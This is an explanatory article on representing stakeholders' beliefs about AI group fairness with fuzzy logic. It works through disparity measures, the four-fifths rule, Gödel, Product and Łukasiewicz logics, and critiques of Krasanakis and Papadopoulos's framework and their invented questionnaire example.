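# Fuzzy logic for representing stakeholders' beliefs about fairness in AI

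## What are group fairness measures and fuzzy truth values?

Group fairness requires an automated system's outcomes or errors to be similar across groups of people, such as men and women or different ethnic groups. Individual fairness instead requires the system to treat similar people similarly, whatever groups they belong to. Researchers in machine learning, the part of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data, check group fairness with statistics that compare one group with another. Fuzzy logic, which comes from a different field, is a family of mathematical logics in which a statement can be partly true.

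Krasanakis and Papadopoulos (2024) combined group fairness measures with fuzzy truth values in *Evaluating AI Group Fairness*. They observe that ideas of a fair system vary with the person and the social setting, and that practitioners often accept small departures from exact equality without explaining why those departures are small enough. They wanted to state a definition of fairness exactly while leaving room for such differences. Following their approach requires some familiarity with disparity measures and the rules for computing degrees of truth, both of which are simple enough to work through by hand.

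### Comparing two groups

Suppose a company uses a program to decide whom to hire. The program selects 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B. The selection rate, meaning the share of a group's applicants who get a job, is 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B.

The simplest comparison is the absolute difference between the rates, 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. It is 0 when the rates match and 1 when the program accepts everyone from one group and nobody from the other. A system has demographic parity (also called statistical parity) when this difference is zero or close enough to it. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, write the condition as a difference of at most ε, a tolerance with no value specified in the formula.

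One can also divide the smaller rate by the larger, which gives 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. A ratio of 1 means parity, and 0 means that one group's rate is zero. Subtracting the ratio from 1 gives 0.33, a measure that grows with the disparity. The disparity in the same 200 decisions can therefore be correctly reported as 0.2 or 0.33, depending on whether one uses the difference between the rates or their ratio.

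The difference and the ratio can give very different impressions. With selection rates of 0.21 and 0.01, the difference is still 0.2, but the ratio has fallen to 0.05 because an applicant from group A is now 21 times as likely to get a job. With rates of 0.002 and 0.001, the ratio is 0.5, which looks serious, while the difference amounts to one hire per thousand applicants. The ratio also depends on which outcome you count. If the program hires 90 per cent of group A and 70 per cent of group B, the difference is 0.2 for both hiring and rejection, but the ratio is 0.78 for the hiring rates and 0.33 for the rejection rates of 0.1 and 0.3.

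Selection rates leave out whether the applicants could do the job. Error rates bring that in, provided that somebody has a record of who was qualified. Suppose the record for the hiring program looks like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 50 |
| Qualified applicants whom the program selects | 54 | 35 |
| Unqualified applicants whom the program selects | 6 | 5 |
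| False negative rate (share of the qualified who miss out) | 6/60 = 0.10 | 15/50 = 0.30 |
| False positive rate (share of the unqualified who get a job) | 6/40 = 0.15 | 5/50 = 0.10 |

An error-rate disparity is the absolute difference between the groups in one of these rates, which here is 0.2 for false negatives and 0.05 for false positives. Researchers call the underlying concern disparate mistreatment, and some add the two differences into a single figure, here 0.25. Two common related criteria are equality of opportunity, which compares selection rates among qualified applicants only (0.9 against 0.7 in the example), and equalised odds, which also compares selection rates among unqualified applicants. In hiring, all of these measures rely on doubtful data, because an employer rarely learns how the people it turned away would have done.

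Common fairness criteria can conflict. A program that made no errors would have equal error rates in both groups, but it would hire 60 people from group A and 50 from group B, which violates demographic parity. More generally, if the program selects qualified applicants at rate t and unqualified ones at rate f in both groups, the groups' selection rates differ by (0.6 − 0.5) × (t − f). This is zero only if t equals f, meaning that qualified and unqualified applicants are equally likely to be selected. Bian and You list twenty fairness measures and likewise describe them as often incompatible, so a system that satisfies some of them may still be unfair.

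Somebody therefore has to choose, and the obvious candidates are the stakeholders, meaning the people and bodies that a system affects or that are responsible for it. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos mention domain experts, policymakers, business owners and underrepresented groups. For the hiring program, the stakeholders would include the applicants, the company, the firm that built the program and the regulator, and there is little reason to expect them to agree. A qualified applicant from group B has most cause to worry about the false negative rate of 0.3. The company pays for unqualified hires, so it may look at false positives first. A regulator may prefer selection rates because it can compute them without deciding who was qualified.

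### The four-fifths rule

A fairness measure does not specify how much disparity is too much. The best-known cut-off comes from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a US federal agency, whose guidelines on employee selection date from 1978. Federal enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure puts a race, sex or ethnic group at a disadvantage (EEOC, 2024). In the example, the highest rate is 0.6 and four-fifths of that is 0.48, so group B's rate of 0.4 is below the cut-off. If the program had selected 49 people from group B, the ratio would have been 0.82, and the agencies would generally not have regarded it as evidence of adverse impact.

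The rule holds only "generally" because the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged members of a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if a recruitment drive has made the pool of applicants unusual. Small numbers are a problem for any ratio. If each group had five applicants, and the program selected three from group A and two from group B, the ratio would again be 0.67, but one more hire from group B would raise it to 1. The rule is a guide for enforcement agencies, not a legal definition of discrimination. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind decades-old EEOC guidelines against unintended discrimination in hiring has gone to the White House for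 review.

Machine-learning researchers have adopted the 0.8 threshold, mostly without its qualifications. Bian and You report a standard definition of disparate impact under which the ratio of favourable predictions between two groups must be at least 0.8. The formula is not limited to hiring and makes no allowance for small samples. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos report that the equivalent 20 per cent margin is also used for error rates. Definitions of disparate mistreatment between men and women often accept a relative difference of up to 20 per cent in false positive rates, and the online version of Aequitas, a toolkit for auditing AI systems, recommends a 20 per cent threshold. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos call the use of the figure for error rates, or for attributes other than gender, unjustified.

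The complaint is right about error rates but goes a little too far on attributes, because the American guidelines cover race and ethnic group as well as sex. Age and disability would have been better examples, since the guidelines expressly exclude the laws that deal with them.

The hiring example shows what goes wrong when the four-fifths cut-off is applied to a new measure. The false positive rates are 0.10 and 0.15, a ratio of 0.67, so the program fails. But the shares of unqualified applicants whom the program correctly turns away are 0.90 and 0.85, a ratio of 0.94, so on that comparison it passes. It also narrowly passes if "20 per cent" is read as a limit on the absolute difference in selection rates, although it fails on the ratio of the same rates. A cut-off of 0.8 may well be defensible for some of these comparisons, but the justification would have to come from the setting and the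 people in it, because borrowing the figure does not provide one.

### Degrees of truth

Any cut-off also discards information. With a limit of 0.8 on the ratio, a value of 0.79 gets the same verdict as 0.10 and the opposite verdict from 0.81. Fuzzy logic allows reasoning with the graded value instead of converting it immediately to a yes or no.

In fuzzy logic, a statement's truth value (its degree of truth) can be any number from 0, wholly false, to 1, wholly true, whereas in classical logic it can only be 0 or 1. For example, the statement "the program treats the two groups differently" might have a truth value of 0.2 or 0.33.

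The idea became widely known through Zadeh's (1965) *Fuzzy Sets*, which begins with classes that lack a sharp boundary. Dogs are clearly animals and rocks are clearly not, but starfish and bacteria are doubtful cases. The classes of "tall men" and "numbers much greater than 1" are similarly unclear. An object is either in an ordinary set or outside it, whereas in a fuzzy set it has a grade of membership between 0 and 1, assigned by a membership function. For numbers much greater than 1, Zadeh suggested a grade of 0.01 for the number 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. Another person could have given 10 a grade of 0.4 without making an error. Zadeh described such an assignment as "precise, albeit subjective", a combination that later made it attractive for recording people's judgements. He was firm that a grade of membership is not a probability.

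He also gave rules for combining sets. Suppose an applicant belongs to the set of experienced people with grade 0.7 and to the set of well-recommended people with grade 0.6. The applicant's grade in the set of people who are both experienced and well recommended is the smaller of the two, 0.6. The grade in the set of people who are experienced, well recommended or both is the larger, 0.7. The grade for "not experienced" is one minus 0.7, or 0.3.

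Reading the grades as truth values turns these set operations into a logic. Such logics are older than fuzzy sets: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* traces one of them to a paper that Jan Łukasiewicz and Alfred Tarski published in 1930. Engineers now use the term "fuzzy logic" loosely for almost any technique that handles degrees. In the narrower sense that Petr Hájek's 1998 monograph established, it is a branch of mathematical logic with axioms and proofs. Its central assumption is truth-functionality, which means that the truth value of a compound statement depends only on the truth values of its parts and can be calculated from them.

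### "And", "if ... then" and "not"

For some purposes, the minimum is an odd reading of "and". If ten statements are each true to degree 0.7, the minimum makes them jointly true to degree 0.7, so the doubts about each statement do not add up. Logicians therefore also allow other functions that behave enough like "and". A t-norm is a function that takes the truth values of X and Y and gives the truth value of "X and Y", subject to a few conditions. The order and grouping of the statements make no difference. Raising the truth value of one part never lowers that of the whole. Combining X with a wholly true statement gives the truth value of X.

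Each t-norm in common use has a matching function for "if X then Y", called the residuum. If x and y are the truth values of X and Y, the residuum gives "if X then Y" the largest truth value z such that the t-norm of x and z does not exceed y. This ensures that when we infer Y from X and "if X then Y", the conclusion is at least as true as the two premises combined.

The three most important t-norms each define a logic. The table gives the formulas from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and the results for x = 0.7 and y = 0.6.

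| Logic | "X and Y" | "If X then Y" | 0.7 and 0.6 | If 0.7 then 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(x, y) | 1 if x ≤ y, otherwise y | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Product | x × y | 1 if x ≤ y, otherwise y/x | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(x + y − 1, 0) | min(1, 1 − x + y) | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The figures in the last column satisfy their definition, because combining "X" with "if X then Y" gives the truth value of Y in each logic. In Gödel logic the minimum of 0.7 and 0.6 is 0.6, in Product logic 0.7 × 0.857 is 0.6, and in Łukasiewicz logic 0.7 + 0.9 − 1 is 0.6. The reverse conditional, "if 0.6 then 0.7", has truth value 1 in all three logics, because a conditional is wholly true whenever its conclusion is at least as true as its condition.

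Krasanakis and Papadopoulos's table of the same formulas mistakenly uses "min" instead of "max" for the Łukasiewicz "and". With "min", the conjunction of two wholly true statements would be wholly false. The paper's later calculations use the correct formula.

The logics differ most in how doubt accumulates when statements are combined. If four statements are each true to degree 0.7, their conjunction has the value 0.7 in Gödel logic and 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, in Product logic. In Łukasiewicz logic, each statement after the first lowers the value by 0.3, down to a minimum of 0, so it falls from 0.7 to 0.4, then 0.1, then 0.

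The logics also differ when the conclusion is slightly less true than the condition. If the condition is true to degree 0.61 and the conclusion to degree 0.60, the conditional has a truth value of 0.99 in Łukasiewicz logic and 0.98 in Product logic, but only 0.60 in Gödel logic, where it would have been 1 had the two values been equal. Łukasiewicz logic is the only logic based on a t-norm in which no connective ever jumps like this. Gödel logic is useful when people can rank statements by how true they are but cannot put reliable numbers on them, because whether a formula is wholly true in Gödel logic depends only on the order of the values.

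All three t-norms in the table are continuous, meaning that a small change in the inputs makes only a small change in the result. Mathematicians have proved that every continuous t-norm can be assembled from pieces of these three. Basic Logic, or BL, is the set of axioms that hold for every continuous t-norm, so anything that follows from those axioms holds in all three logics. For example, "X, and if X then Y" always has the smaller of the two truth values x and y, whichever continuous t-norm one uses for "and", as the check on the table's last column illustrated. An author can therefore write a definition in BL and reason about it before anyone has picked a particular t-norm.

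There are two kinds of negation, and they can give opposite answers. Strong negation treats "not X" as "if X then something false", so its value is the residuum with y set to 0. In Łukasiewicz logic, this is 1 − x. In Gödel and Product logic, it is 1 if X is wholly false and 0 otherwise. If "the groups are treated differently" has a truth value of 0.01, its strong negation is 0.99 in Łukasiewicz logic and 0 in the other two.

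The weak negation of X is one minus the truth value of X in any of the logics, as with the complement of a fuzzy set. In Łukasiewicz logic it is the same as strong negation. In Gödel and Product logic it is milder, so a statement and its weak negation can be partly true together. If X has a truth value of 0.7, "X and not X" has a truth value of 0.3 in Gödel logic and 0.21 in Product logic with weak negation, but 0 in all three logics with strong negation. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos want fairness and bias to exclude each other, so they define fairness with strong negation. They accept that any bias then makes a system completely unfair in Gödel and Product logic.

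They propose writing a definition of group fairness once, as a formula of Basic Logic that mentions no threshold or particular setting. In each setting, the stakeholders supply the truth values of the formula's simple statements, and their answers to plain questions determine which logic is used. The rules of that logic then turn those values into a truth value for the statement that the system is fair.

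## How is a definition of group fairness written in fuzzy logic?

Earlier work defined fairness in ordinary two-valued logic, where a system is either fair or unfair. *Towards Formal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Ignatiev, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as fair if changing a person's protected features, such as gender or race, never changes the model's decision when everything else about the person stays the same. In symbols, a model φ is fair if φ(x, y₁) = φ(x, y₂) for every x, y₁ and y₂, where y₁ and y₂ are settings of the protected features and x is the person's other features.

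A single counterexample makes a model unfair, and a computer can search for one among all possible people. Ignatiev and colleagues trained models on four standard data sets, which deal with reoffending, income, credit and the promotion of firefighters. They ran 110 checks, each on one model and one protected feature, and the models passed two. A failed check doesn't measure how much gender or race matters, because a model that would treat one imaginable applicant differently fails just as a model that rejects every woman does. Exact fairness can also reduce accuracy. If the training data contain two people who differ only in a protected feature and had different outcomes, no fair model can reproduce the data perfectly.

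They defend their criterion by proving that, among useful tests for bias in a data set, only theirs meets a short list of conditions. One condition is that two decisions must be enough to prove bias. This excludes every test that compares rates, because two decisions cannot show that a company hires 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another. They admit that the condition is restrictive and that other notions of fairness become possible without it. A hiring program that uses only years of experience would pass their test whatever its selection rates.

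Demographic parity changes even more when it is written in logic. *Toward A Logical Theory Of Fairness and Bias* (Belle, 2023) uses a logic of knowledge and action, meant for software agents that plan a series of steps. In this logic, an agent achieves demographic parity in lending if it knows that all men and all women have the loan, which amounts to everybody having it. A bank that lends to half the men and half the women has parity in the usual statistical sense but not in this one. Belle left out probabilities to study the principles first, and describes the definitions as only loosely inspired by those in machine learning.

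Newer work in this tradition is subtler but still judges each decision as either fair or unfair. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, consider a company that gives a bonus to men who meet their goals and to women who meet their goals. If the data record "male" and "female" as separate features, a naive check can change one without the other, creating an impossible person and wrongly flagging the decision as unfair. They rule out impossible combinations and call a decision fair if it has an explanation that uses no protected feature.

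Krasanakis and Papadopoulos object that earlier definitions of this kind leave no room for small deviations. Such definitions either convert graded quantities into a yes or no too soon, or require exact fairness whatever the loss of accuracy. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos also think that probability alone does not solve the problem, because probability theory does not justify the usual cut-offs. Their objection is sound but incomplete, because they overlook a difference in what is being tested. Ignatiev and colleagues test whether a protected feature can affect a decision, and a graded version of that test would still not compare the groups' rates.

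### The four propositions

The framework has two basic statements. Group membership, S, stands for "the system encounters a member of the group", and discrimination, E, for "the system treats the groups differently". Both are deliberately vague, because stakeholders are supposed to settle what they mean in each setting. Their truth values are s and e. Four propositions then connect them with bias and fairness:

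| | Definition | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Imbalance | Imb is a conditional, S → (some property). It is wholly true if s = 0; otherwise Imb → E must be wholly true. | If a member of group B applies, that person is at a disadvantage. |
| 2. Bias | Bias = S & Imb | A member of group B applies, and the imbalance holds. |
| 3. Fairness | Fair = ¬Bias, with strong negation | There is no bias. |
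| 4. Discrimination (optional) | E = the weak negation of M(S) ↔ M(S′) | The two groups' hiring results are distinguishable. |

The second half of Proposition 1 means that the truth value of Imb cannot exceed e, so a definition of imbalance may understate the measured discrimination but not overstate it.

It might seem simpler to define bias as imbalance and leave out Proposition 2. The trouble is that a conditional with a false condition is true. If nobody from group B ever applies, "if a member of group B applies, that person is at a disadvantage" has a truth value of 1, in classical and fuzzy logic alike. Joining it to S with "and" removes the difficulty, since bias is then 0 whenever s is 0. (The proof of one of the paper's theorems gives a bias of 1 in this case, which is the value of the imbalance.)

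### The standard form of bias

Proposition 1 does not specify the "some property" in the conditional, so there are endless possible definitions of imbalance. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos replace them all with a single pattern:

Imb = S → (S & E & F)

F is a free statement that the writer of a definition can fill in. The pattern itself may not satisfy Proposition 1, but it is meant to give the same value for bias as the definition it replaces.

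The formula for bias follows in two steps. Write ⋆ for the t-norm and f for the truth value of F. Bias is S & Imb, which has the form "X, and if X then Y", so its value is the smaller of s and s ⋆ e ⋆ f. Since a t-norm never gives a result larger than any of its inputs, the second is the smaller (or the two are equal), and so

bias = s ⋆ e ⋆ f.

F can express any further condition that a disparity must meet to count as bias, so it can lower the bias but never raise it. For example, the American guidelines on employee selection take into account whether a recruitment drive has made the pool of applicants unusual. F could then be "the applicant pool does not explain the gap". If s is 0.9, e is 0.33 and the stakeholders give F a truth value of 0.5, the bias in Product logic is about 0.15, compared with 0.3 if F were wholly true.

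Bias is therefore at most s ⋆ e. The propositions imply the same limit without the standard form. They require imbalance to be at most e when s is above 0, so S & Imb is at most s ⋆ e. Setting f to 1 gives this limit, which Krasanakis and Papadopoulos call the worst-case bias. They suggest using it when nobody has a further condition to add, because a system that is completely fair by this standard is also completely fair under any other definition that satisfies the propositions.

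### Discrimination in each logic

Stakeholders can supply e directly, for example by answering a questionnaire. Alternatively, Proposition 4 calculates it from a property of each group. Let M(S) be "members of this group get hired", with the group's selection rate m as its truth value, and let M(S′) be the same statement about the other group, with truth value m′. The groups are indistinguishable in this respect if each statement implies the other:

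(M(S) → M(S′)) & (M(S′) → M(S))

Of these two conditionals, the one from the smaller rate to the larger always has a truth value of 1, so the conjunction has the value of the other. Discrimination is one minus that value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines two-way implication with the minimum instead of the t-norm, but the result is the same because one of the two values is 1.

For selection rates of 0.6 and 0.4, "if 0.6 then 0.4" has these truth values:

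- In Łukasiewicz logic it is 1 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.8, so discrimination is 0.2. In general, discrimination is the absolute difference between the rates.
- In Product logic it is 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67, so discrimination is 0.33. In general, it is one minus the ratio of the smaller rate to the larger.
- In Gödel logic it is 0.4, so discrimination is 0.6. In general, it is one minus the smaller rate, provided that the rates differ.

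The same definition of group fairness gives either the absolute difference or the ratio, depending on which fuzzy logic is used.

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos say that discrimination in Gödel logic is always one minus the smaller of the two groups' rates, but this is wrong when the rates are equal. If both groups have a selection rate of 0.6, the formula gives 0.4, but their definition gives 0, because each statement then wholly implies the other. They also conclude that a system can be completely fair in Gödel logic only if the property is wholly true of both groups, but Proposition 4 requires only that the rates be equal. Applied to accuracy, the formula gives one minus the accuracy for the worst-served group. This is a good measure of how badly a system can serve people, but it doesn't measure discrimination between groups, because it stays high when the system serves everybody equally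 badly.

The following table applies the corrected definition to several pairs of rates, including the error rates of the hiring program.

| Property M | Rates | Łukasiewicz | Product | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets hired | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Gets hired | 0.60 and 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Gets hired | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gets hired if qualified | 0.90 and 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
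| Misses out if qualified | 0.10 and 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Gödel discrimination jumps from 0 to 0.41 when one group's rate drops by one percentage point. It also ignores the larger rate, so 0.90 and 0.40 give the same value as 0.41 and 0.40. It would be a poor choice for rates measured on a sample of applicants, where small differences arise by chance.

The last two rows describe the same decisions, but only Łukasiewicz logic gives them the same value. In Gödel logic, the value of 0.90 comes from the group with the smaller error rate, which is the group that does better. "One minus the worse value" is therefore an accurate description only if a higher M is better.

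Proposition 4 uses weak negation because strong negation would miss almost all discrimination in Gödel and Product logic. With rates of 0.6 and 0.4, "the groups are indistinguishable" is partly true in both logics, so its strong negation has a truth value of 0. The groups would count as different only if one had a rate of exactly zero and the other did not. But weak negation is not part of Basic Logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among the connectives that logicians add to fuzzy logics to make them more expressive. A definition that includes Proposition 4 is therefore not strictly a formula of Basic Logic, although the calculations still work.

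### Where a tolerance comes from

In Łukasiewicz logic the worst-case bias is s + e − 1, or 0 if that is negative. It is therefore 0 whenever

e ≤ 1 − s,

and up to that point the system is completely fair. In this logic 1 − s is also the truth value of "the system does not encounter a member of the group", so Krasanakis and Papadopoulos interpret the tolerance as that statement's degree of truth.

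The hiring program's selection rates differ by 0.2. If s is 0.8, the tolerance is also 0.2, so there is no bias and the fairness is 1. If s is 0.9, the tolerance falls to 0.1, the bias is 0.1 and the fairness is 0.9. If s is 1, the tolerance is 0 and the fairness is 0.8. Bias rises gradually from 0 once the difference exceeds the tolerance, so the verdict does not change suddenly as it does with the usual cut-off.

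The derivation lets people discuss a number that was previously unexplained. On this reading, anyone who accepts a difference of 20 percentage points treats group membership as true to degree 0.8, and stakeholders can be asked whether they agree. Whether the question makes sense to them will depend on what "encounter" means. For instance, if s is the group's share of the population, the smallest groups get the widest tolerance.

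The argument also has a gap. In Łukasiewicz logic, a conditional with S as its condition has a truth value of at least 1 − s, its value when the conclusion is wholly false. Proposition 1 requires such a conditional to have a truth value of at most e. If s is 0.3 and e is 0.2, the imbalance would have to be at least 0.7 and at most 0.2, which is impossible. This happens whenever s is above 0 and e is below 1 − s, so no statement qualifies as an imbalance inside the tolerance. The simplest repair is to drop imbalance and define worst-case bias directly as S & E, which gives the same formula, s ⋆ e, and is easier to explain to stakeholders.

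Product logic and Gödel logic don't have this tolerance. The worst-case bias is s × e in Product logic and the smaller of s and e in Gödel logic, and both are 0 only if s or e is 0. A definition in Product logic has to use the free statement F to ignore small disparities.

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos suggest a clause with a new statement, Tol, whose truth value t is the tolerance. F is the strong negation of the weak negation of "Tol → E". If e is at least t, the conditional is wholly true, so its weak negation is 0 and F is 1. If e is less than t, the conditional is less than wholly true, so its weak negation is above 0 and F is 0. (The paper gives the condition for F being 1 as e > t, which is wrong when the two are equal.) Together, the two negations are equivalent to the operator that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes as △, which keeps a truth value of 1 and turns every other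 value into 0.

With t set to 0.2, this clause nearly matches the four-fifths rule. Suppose again that the program hires 60 of 100 applicants from group A, and let s be 0.9. If it hires 48 of 100 from group B, the ratio is 0.8, e is 0.2, and the bias is 0.18. If it hires 49, e is 0.18 and the bias is 0. The clause and the rule disagree only at 48, which the rule accepts because the ratio is not below four-fifths. But one extra hire now changes the verdict from completely unfair to completely fair, which is the kind of jump that graded truth values were supposed to avoid.

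The clause also needs a justification for t. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos give the example of numerical imprecision, where t is how inexact a computed measure is. That would justify ignoring a disparity in the sixth decimal place, but hardly one of 20 per cent. In Product logic, someone still has to choose the tolerance on grounds outside the logic.

### Two existing criteria in the new notation

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos also use the framework to reinterpret measures that other researchers proposed. One is ABROCA, the Absolute Between-ROC Area, which education researchers often use, for example to check models that predict students' grades.

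Many programs give each person a score and leave the user to choose the cut-off. A lower cut-off accepts more of the qualified people but also more of the unqualified. The ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting, for each cut-off, the share of qualified people accepted (the true positive rate) against the share of unqualified people accepted (the false positive rate). The area under the curve summarises how well the program separates qualified from unqualified people. ABROCA is the area between the curves for two groups. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers and Baker, 2024) points out that ABROCA can reveal differences in performance between groups even when the areas under their curves are similar. This happens when the curves cross.

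In fuzzy logic, ABROCA is the average Łukasiewicz discrimination between the groups' true positive rates, taken over all false positive rates. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos replace this average with the average Product discrimination, which is one minus the ratio of the smaller true positive rate to the larger, and call the result RBROCA, with R for "relative". For example, let r be the false positive rate. If the groups' true positive rates are r^0.5 and r, the areas under the curves are 0.67 and 0.5, so ABROCA is 0.17. If they are r^0.2 and r^0.5, the areas are 0.83 and 0.67, and ABROCA is again 0.17. But RBROCA is 0.33 for the first pair and 0.23 for the second, because the same absolute gap is a larger fraction of a lower true positive rate.

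Krasanakis and Papadopoulos found similar contrasts in synthetic data, where ABROCA closely followed the difference between the areas and RBROCA did not. This shows that the two measures differ, but not that RBROCA is better at detecting unfair treatment. They argue for RBROCA because Product logic can represent probabilities, whereas they know of no way to do this in Łukasiewicz logic that would suit ABROCA. That argument gives a researcher who cares about absolute gaps in opportunity little reason to switch to RBROCA.

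Random variation is a more practical problem. In simulations, Borchers and Baker drew two groups from populations with identical ROC curves and still obtained inflated values of ABROCA. An area cannot be negative, so random differences between samples add to it and never cancel out. The distribution of ABROCA was also highly skewed, depending on the sample size and on how evenly the data were divided between positive and negative cases. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) therefore presents a significance test for the measure. RBROCA cannot be negative either, so in Product logic, without a tolerance clause, a difference due entirely to chance is enough to reduce the fairness of a system to 0.

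The other criterion deals with individuals. J. N. Hooker and H. P. Williams published it in 2012 as a compromise between helping the worst-off person and maximising the total benefit. Let uᵢ be the utility of person i, meaning how well off that person is, and let u_min be the lowest utility of anyone. The score to be maximised is

hw = −δ + Σ max(u_min + δ, uᵢ),

where the sum covers everybody and δ is a number that somebody has to choose. Suppose there are two people and δ is 0.2. If their utilities are 0.1 and 0.2, the score is 0.4. Raising the better-off person to 0.3 leaves it at 0.4, but raising the worse-off person to 0.2 increases it to 0.6. If the utilities are 0.1 and 0.5, however, an extra 0.1 for either person adds the same amount. In this example, then, δ is the gap beyond which the worse-off person no longer has priority. Hooker and Williams themselves called the choice of δ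 "clearly judgemental".

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos try to give δ a meaning by treating it as the truth value of a statement in Łukasiewicz logic. They treat each person as a group of one. Their formula reproduces the original score only up to a value of 1 − δ, where it stops rising (they say it stops at 1). With δ at 0.2, a pair of people with utilities of 0.5 and 0.6 gets a value of 0.8, and so does a pair with utilities of 0.7 and 0.9. They therefore propose a variant for people with high utilities. It gives the first pair 0.2 and the second 0.6, but it gives 0 to a pair with utilities of 0.3 and 0.4.

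Their interpretation of δ depends on rewriting the bias against each person in the standard form, and this step fails. They give group membership the value 1 − uᵢ, discrimination the value 1 − δ − u_min, and bias the smaller of the two. For the person with a utility of 0.6 in the first case, these values are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. But no bias in the framework can exceed the worst-case bias, which in Łukasiewicz logic is 0.4 + 0.3 − 1. This is negative and therefore counts as 0, which rules out a bias of 0.3. Even without this error, the interpretation would be circular, because they define discrimination in terms of δ and then explain δ in terms of discrimination.

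## How are stakeholders' beliefs turned into truth values?

The formula for bias, s ⋆ e ⋆ f, gives no number until somebody supplies its three truth values and picks a t-norm. Elicitation is the work of getting these from people in a form that the formula can use. For the hiring program, the stakeholders have to settle:

- the discrimination value e, or the property from which to calculate it
- what it means to "encounter a member of the group", and the value s
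- whether a disparity must meet some further condition to count as bias, and the value f if so
- which logic to use.

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos want stakeholders to answer in ordinary language without seeing a formula. They suggest that people could negotiate until they agree on the truth values, or a program could learn them from situations that people have already judged.

Stakeholders have much to negotiate, including what s measures. One suggested reading is how socially separated the group is from the rest of the population. Another is the chance of meeting a member of the group, which is 5 per cent in the paper's worked example. A small, isolated minority would have a high s on the first reading and a low s on the second.

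### Questions for choosing a logic

To choose a logic, stakeholders consider what happens when several uncertain statements have to be true together, which is where the three logics differ most. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos offer three answers:

- If adding uncertain statements eventually makes the whole completely false, use Łukasiewicz logic.
- If the whole is never weaker than its weakest part, use Gödel logic.
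- If a kernel of the original truth always remains, use Product logic.

They describe these cases as non-overlapping, but the third answer is also true of Gödel logic, where the minimum of several values above 0 is above 0. The overlap affects their own example, in which the imagined stakeholders care most about preserving a kernel of truth. That answer should lead to Product logic, but the example continues in Gödel logic.

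Two yes-or-no questions would avoid the overlap. The first is whether adding another uncertain statement makes the combined statement less true, even if the added statement is no weaker than the others. If it doesn't, Gödel logic fits. If it does, the second question is whether enough such statements could make the combined statement completely false. Łukasiewicz logic fits if they could, and Product logic fits if they couldn't.

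More seriously, people may not realise what their answer commits them to. If e comes from comparing the groups' rates, they are also choosing between differences with a tolerance (Łukasiewicz logic) and ratios without one (Product logic). Someone could easily believe that a kernel of truth always remains but still prefer differences to ratios.

Asking stakeholders about the disparities themselves would be more direct. Suppose one company hires 60 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B, and another hires 2 per cent and 1 per cent. Stakeholders could be asked whether the two companies are equally discriminatory. Answering "yes" favours Product logic, because the ratio is 0.5 in both cases. Answering "no, the first is much worse" favours Łukasiewicz logic, because the differences are 0.3 and 0.01. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos leave room for such questions, since they say that other properties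 of the logics could also be put in everyday terms.

### A questionnaire with invented answers

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos illustrate the elicitation of e with an example about race discrimination in hiring. They assume that the stakeholders cannot agree on which property to compare between the groups, so e has to come from their judgements of particular cases. The procedure has four steps:

1. Stakeholders look at five sets of hiring results and rate the discrimination in each from 0 to 1. They do not have to decide whether it is acceptable, because the rest of the formula is supposed to deal with that.
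2. Stakeholders and experts on bias look for measures that roughly follow the same principles as the ratings. In the example, they settle on the difference between the selection rates and one minus their ratio.
3. Programmers train a small neural network, a program that adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match a set of examples, to turn the two measures into a rating.
4. Stakeholders look at any remaining deviations from their ratings. If they object, the programmers train the network again or choose other measures.

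The authors made up all the answers and leave rigorous elicitation to later work. The table gives their figures and the selection rates that the two measures imply.

| Selection rates | One minus the ratio | Difference | Discrimination according to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% and 0% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Impossible | 0.33 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% and 25% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

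The third row must contain a mistake, because two rates with a difference of 0 cannot have a ratio of 0.67. The network reproduces the ratings in the other four rows, and the imagined stakeholders accept its deviation from the rating in the third.

This close fit is weak evidence that the network has captured anyone's beliefs. The paper describes a two-layer network with "64 hidden layers", which presumably means 64 units in one hidden layer. Such a network has 257 adjustable parameters to fit only five ratings. The paper acknowledges that the network was tested on the same five cases, so the test cannot show whether it would agree with the stakeholders about a new case.

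Five ratings allow a wide range of truth values for other cases, if we assume only that discrimination never falls when both measures rise. For the hiring program with selection rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the measures are 0.33 and 0.2. The ratings then imply that e is at most 0.4, because the cases in the second and fifth rows are at least as bad on both measures. But if we ignore the impossible row, e could be as low as 0. With s at 0.8 in Łukasiewicz logic, the program's fairness could be anything from 0.8 to 1. For rates of 0.9 and 0.3, e could be anything from 0.4 to 1, and the fairness anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The network will give a single value in each case, but that value will depend partly on how the programmers set up the network.

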